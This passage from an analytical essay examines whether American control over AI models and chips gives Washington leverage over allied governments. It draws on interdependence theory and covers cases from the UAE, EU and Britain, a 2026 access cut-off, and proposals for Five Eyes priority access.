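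Wagner objects that unequal dependence does not by itself bring political influence. In the ministry example, the arrangement is worth 24 in total, 18 to the ministry and 6 to the supplier. If the two sides are equally patient, bargaining theory predicts that they will split the gain equally, so the supplier will raise its fee by 6. Each side would then lose 12 from a break, and the supplier would have used its whole advantage to get the higher fee. To get a political concession as well, it would have to pay the ministry. Suppose the concession is worth 5 to the supplier's side. If granting it would leave the ministry worse off by 3, the two can agree on a price in between. If it would leave the ministry worse off by 8, they can't, however unequal their dependence was at the start.

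The objection is weaker for AI because the company sets the fee while its home government would want the concession. When OpenAI charges little, the ministry keeps most of the gain and has more to lose if Washington cuts off access. Discounts and free credits can therefore increase the American government's leverage even if nobody planned it. The generous prices Germany paid in the 1930s had much the same effect.

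In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) look at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Money and information flow through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect), if its domestic institutions allow it to give the necessary orders. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both. On the internet, the United States could gather information but had no institution that could demand the exclusion of other states.

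Until June 2026, AI models were like the internet in this respect. American law could make a developer hand over data it held, but nobody had used the law to stop foreigners from querying a model. The directive provided a way to do that, although no court has ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, accepts that weaponized interdependence is real but argues that commentators see it everywhere. He argues that controlling a hub makes attempts at coercion more likely without improving their chances of success, and that many fail because the targets have prepared for them. Overuse also drives users away. China's withholding of rare-earth exports from Japan in 2010 appeared to succeed, but it weakened China's ability to coerce in the long term.

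In Drezner's account, a hub is more durable when each user benefits from the presence of the others, as with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. A chatbot works just as well for a ministry if no other government uses it, so it is easier to leave. High fixed costs also protect a hub, and frontier training has very high ones, but rapid innovation undermines it. American leverage is therefore likely to last longer over chips than over most uses of models.

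### Which advantages the parties have used

A developer can set the terms and price of a model and decide who gets it first. Microsoft used that power against the Israeli unit in 2025, with little effect because the unit could take its data elsewhere. OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs gave British ministers a reason to change both, but it shows possible leverage at most, because a company that simply expected to lose money on the site would also have paused. OpenAI first asked partner governments to invest in Stargate, but many later partners gave it users instead, which suggests that its leverage over them was not strong.

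The home government can license, delay or forbid access to a company's models. The US government used all three powers on Anthropic in June 2026, and the company made several promises to get its models released. The government is not reported to have demanded anything from the allies who lost access, so it showed its power over them without using it as leverage. The same is true of the White House's request that delayed testing by Britain's AI Security Institute.

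The government may since have gained a more precise tool in Gold Eagle, the programme that Constantin says is behind its reported control over who gets new models. Officials who control a list of names could offer one ally a place on it and refuse another. Constantin's account gives no indication that they have.

Recipient governments can bargain with land, energy, capital, regulation, access to their markets and sometimes skill in testing models. The UAE has used its capital and energy most openly, by promising investment in American data centres as part of the deal that brought it chips. Britain appears to have relied more on persuasion to regain early access for its institute, since no public account reports that it threatened to withhold anything.

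Regulation gives a recipient leverage when a developer wants to sell a product in its market, but not when the developer would rather withhold a restricted model. The EU therefore had little regulatory leverage over Anthropic when it wanted access to Mythos in the spring of 2026.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies should use their wider strengths in AI negotiations. They mention the Dutch company ASML, the world's leading maker of the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the chips. This leverage is large but so far only potential. It is also mutual, because ASML makes important parts of its most advanced machines in the United States and could not easily stop supplying Americans without endangering its own production.

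### Supply tied to other policies

Washington has linked AI supply to other matters at least four times since 2023.

| Supply | What Washington wanted | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and investment for the UAE and its company G42 | Fewer ties with China | Agreed, and at least partly carried out |
| Chips for the EU | European security rules in line with American ones | Written into a trade statement as an intention |
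| Chips and other protected technology for any country | An end to digital taxes and rules that affect American companies | Threatened in public |
| Official cooperation on AI with Britain | Concessions on trade, including the digital services tax | Suspended, according to press reports |

The UAE is the clearest case. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not otherwise deepen its work with American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the UAE's later limits on cooperation with China as an example of what other states may have to accept in return for continued access. The UAE gained a great deal, so both sides were better off, as in the bargains Wagner describes, but the threat of losing the chips still determined much of what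 it conceded.

The EU's commitment is looser. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with US ones. The United States said it would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place.

On 25 August 2025, four days after that statement, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that countries with digital taxes, legislation or regulations would face extra tariffs and export restrictions on American technology and chips unless they removed these measures. This is the most direct evidence that Washington is willing to use AI supply against allies' digital rules. The threat seems to have had little effect. Eleven days later the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case, although the EU's trade commissioner had reportedly delayed the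 decision for several days. Because the post also threatened tariffs, a European retreat would not have shown that the threat to restrict chips mattered.

In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI and other fields. In December, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the deal because of slow progress on trade, and that its complaints included Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Commercial supply continued, and soon afterwards the British government chose Anthropic to help build its GOV.UK assistant.

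None of the four cases involved a threat to switch off a model. One likely reason is that officials have required licences for advanced chips for years and were used to bargaining with them, whereas they gained power over running models in June 2026. Later bargains may therefore differ.

### A common base or a means of coercion

OpenAI justifies its country programme partly by the idea of "democratic AI". OpenAI defines this as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles, and gives as examples people's freedom to choose how they work with it, safeguards against governments using it to amass control, and free competition. The argument that supplying allies binds them to a common democratic technology base has four premises:

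1. Countries that do not get AI from American companies will get it from authoritarian states.
2. American models and infrastructure carry democratic principles with them.
3. Countries that build on this technology will stay with it.
4. Sharing it will make allies more willing to cooperate and safer.

The premise that countries must choose between American and Chinese AI leaves out Mistral and models that a government runs itself. It is more plausible for data centres in countries that can't pay for them alone, since few suppliers outside the United States and China can offer the whole package. OpenAI can support its claim that OpenAI for Countries spreads democratic AI by pointing to its rule that ChatGPT must tell users when a law has made it leave something out. But that rule does not stop a government from using other tools to control people, and the programme's first partner was the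 UAE. The programme's promise of free competition also fits badly with having partners build on one company's models.

The fourth premise weakened most in June 2026, when Washington treated allies like any other foreigners and then restored access for American organisations first. Sharing a supplier probably helps with routine defence, as when NATO and national agencies use the same tools to find flaws. But allies could cooperate just as well on a model that no single member could withdraw.

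Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, that supplying allies gives Washington a means of coercing them:

1. The United States can stop American companies from supplying allies at short notice.
2. Allies would lose more from this than the United States would.
3. Washington wants things from allies that it would use this power to get.
4. Allies would give in rather than switch supplier or bear the loss.

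The June directive established the first premise. The second holds for cyber defence and new chips but not for most office work, where an ally has good substitutes. The August 2025 threat and the Emirati agreement give the third solid support for chips, but the evidence is much weaker for models. The fourth is the weakest, since the EU did not visibly give in. Drezner adds, though, that controlling a hub makes it easier to pressure allies, because the sender loses little and needs no partners. Earlier research found that sanctions work better when the two sides expect few future conflicts, which is more often true of allies than of enemies.

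The two arguments depend mainly on whether allies stay by choice. If they could leave within weeks but stay because American models are better, there is a common base and little leverage. If they stay because leaving would be expensive, that cost holds the base together, but Washington could also threaten them with it. Estonia's schools are probably in the first position, since they are putting their contract out to tender. The UAE is in the second, with billions of dollars invested in data centres that need American chips.

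In practice, coercion would also damage the common base, because each use gives allies another reason to pay for substitutes. An administration that valued the base would therefore gain by limiting its own power to withdraw access. If it refused, that would not prove it intended coercion, because it might want to be able to withdraw a model it considered dangerous.

### Priority access for the Five Eyes

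Some American politicians want to treat close allies better. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman working with the Republican Jay Obernolte on AI legislation, says Australia should have priority access to the most capable American tools. Head Topics, an aggregator that edits reports partly by machine, also quotes her criticizing the decision to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. She wants a unified "Western stack" of software. The Democrats won a majority in Congress in November 2026, which improves the prospects of such ideas, but the president would still have to sign a law. Trahan's remarks came without bill text for priority access.

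Whether priority would have helped in June 2026 depends on the form it took. An early place in the queue would not have helped, because Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. Exempting Five Eyes citizens would have failed for the same reason the original order did, since Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. Exempting named agencies could have worked, as the list of trusted American organisations did two weeks later. Woodward and Rogoyski propose something similar, with developers keeping access open for allied cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders even when they restrict everyone else.

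They also want the packages Washington sells abroad to include enforceable guarantees of continuity and a right to buy a fallback. Such a right could be more useful than compensation, because an agency defending a network during an attack needs a working model that week, and money paid a year later would not replace it.

Any such arrangement has two drawbacks. Exempting only the Five Eyes countries would leave other allies, such as Germany, Japan and Estonia, more exposed to pressure. A government with a guarantee would also have less reason to pay for a substitute. If Washington broke its promise five years later, that government would lose more than one that had never trusted the guarantee.

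### Leverage that nobody uses

Suppose a finance ministry is considering a digital tax that would be worth 3 units to the country. It believes there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington would respond by cutting off the AI service the ministry's offices rely on, which would do 18 units of harm. The expected loss is 3.6 units, so the ministry drops the tax. If its offices had a tested fallback, the cut-off would do 3 units of harm, the expected loss would be 0.6, and the ministry would go ahead with the tax.

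Nobody threatened anything in this example, and officials in Washington may never have heard of the tax. The 20 per cent is the ministry's own estimate, and the ministry would have dropped the tax even if Washington had never considered a cut-off over it. Drezner similarly writes that weaponised interdependence casts a long shadow even where it is weak or does not exist.

Liu and Yang's model predicts that a government that expects a partner to exploit its dependence will reduce that dependence in advance, above all for goods that are hard to replace. Spending on national computing capacity fits this prediction, although governments also spend on it for jobs and prestige. Fear of being exploited can therefore lead a government to give way on a tax this year but also make it harder to pressure in five years.

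Leverage over AI supply is difficult to measure. A year could pass without threats or concessions because Washington had no leverage, or because its leverage was so strong that nobody tested it. Researchers could try to tell these cases apart by comparing similar countries with and without a working fallback to see which weakened or withdrew draft digital laws after June 2026, but this would miss laws that officials decided not to draft.
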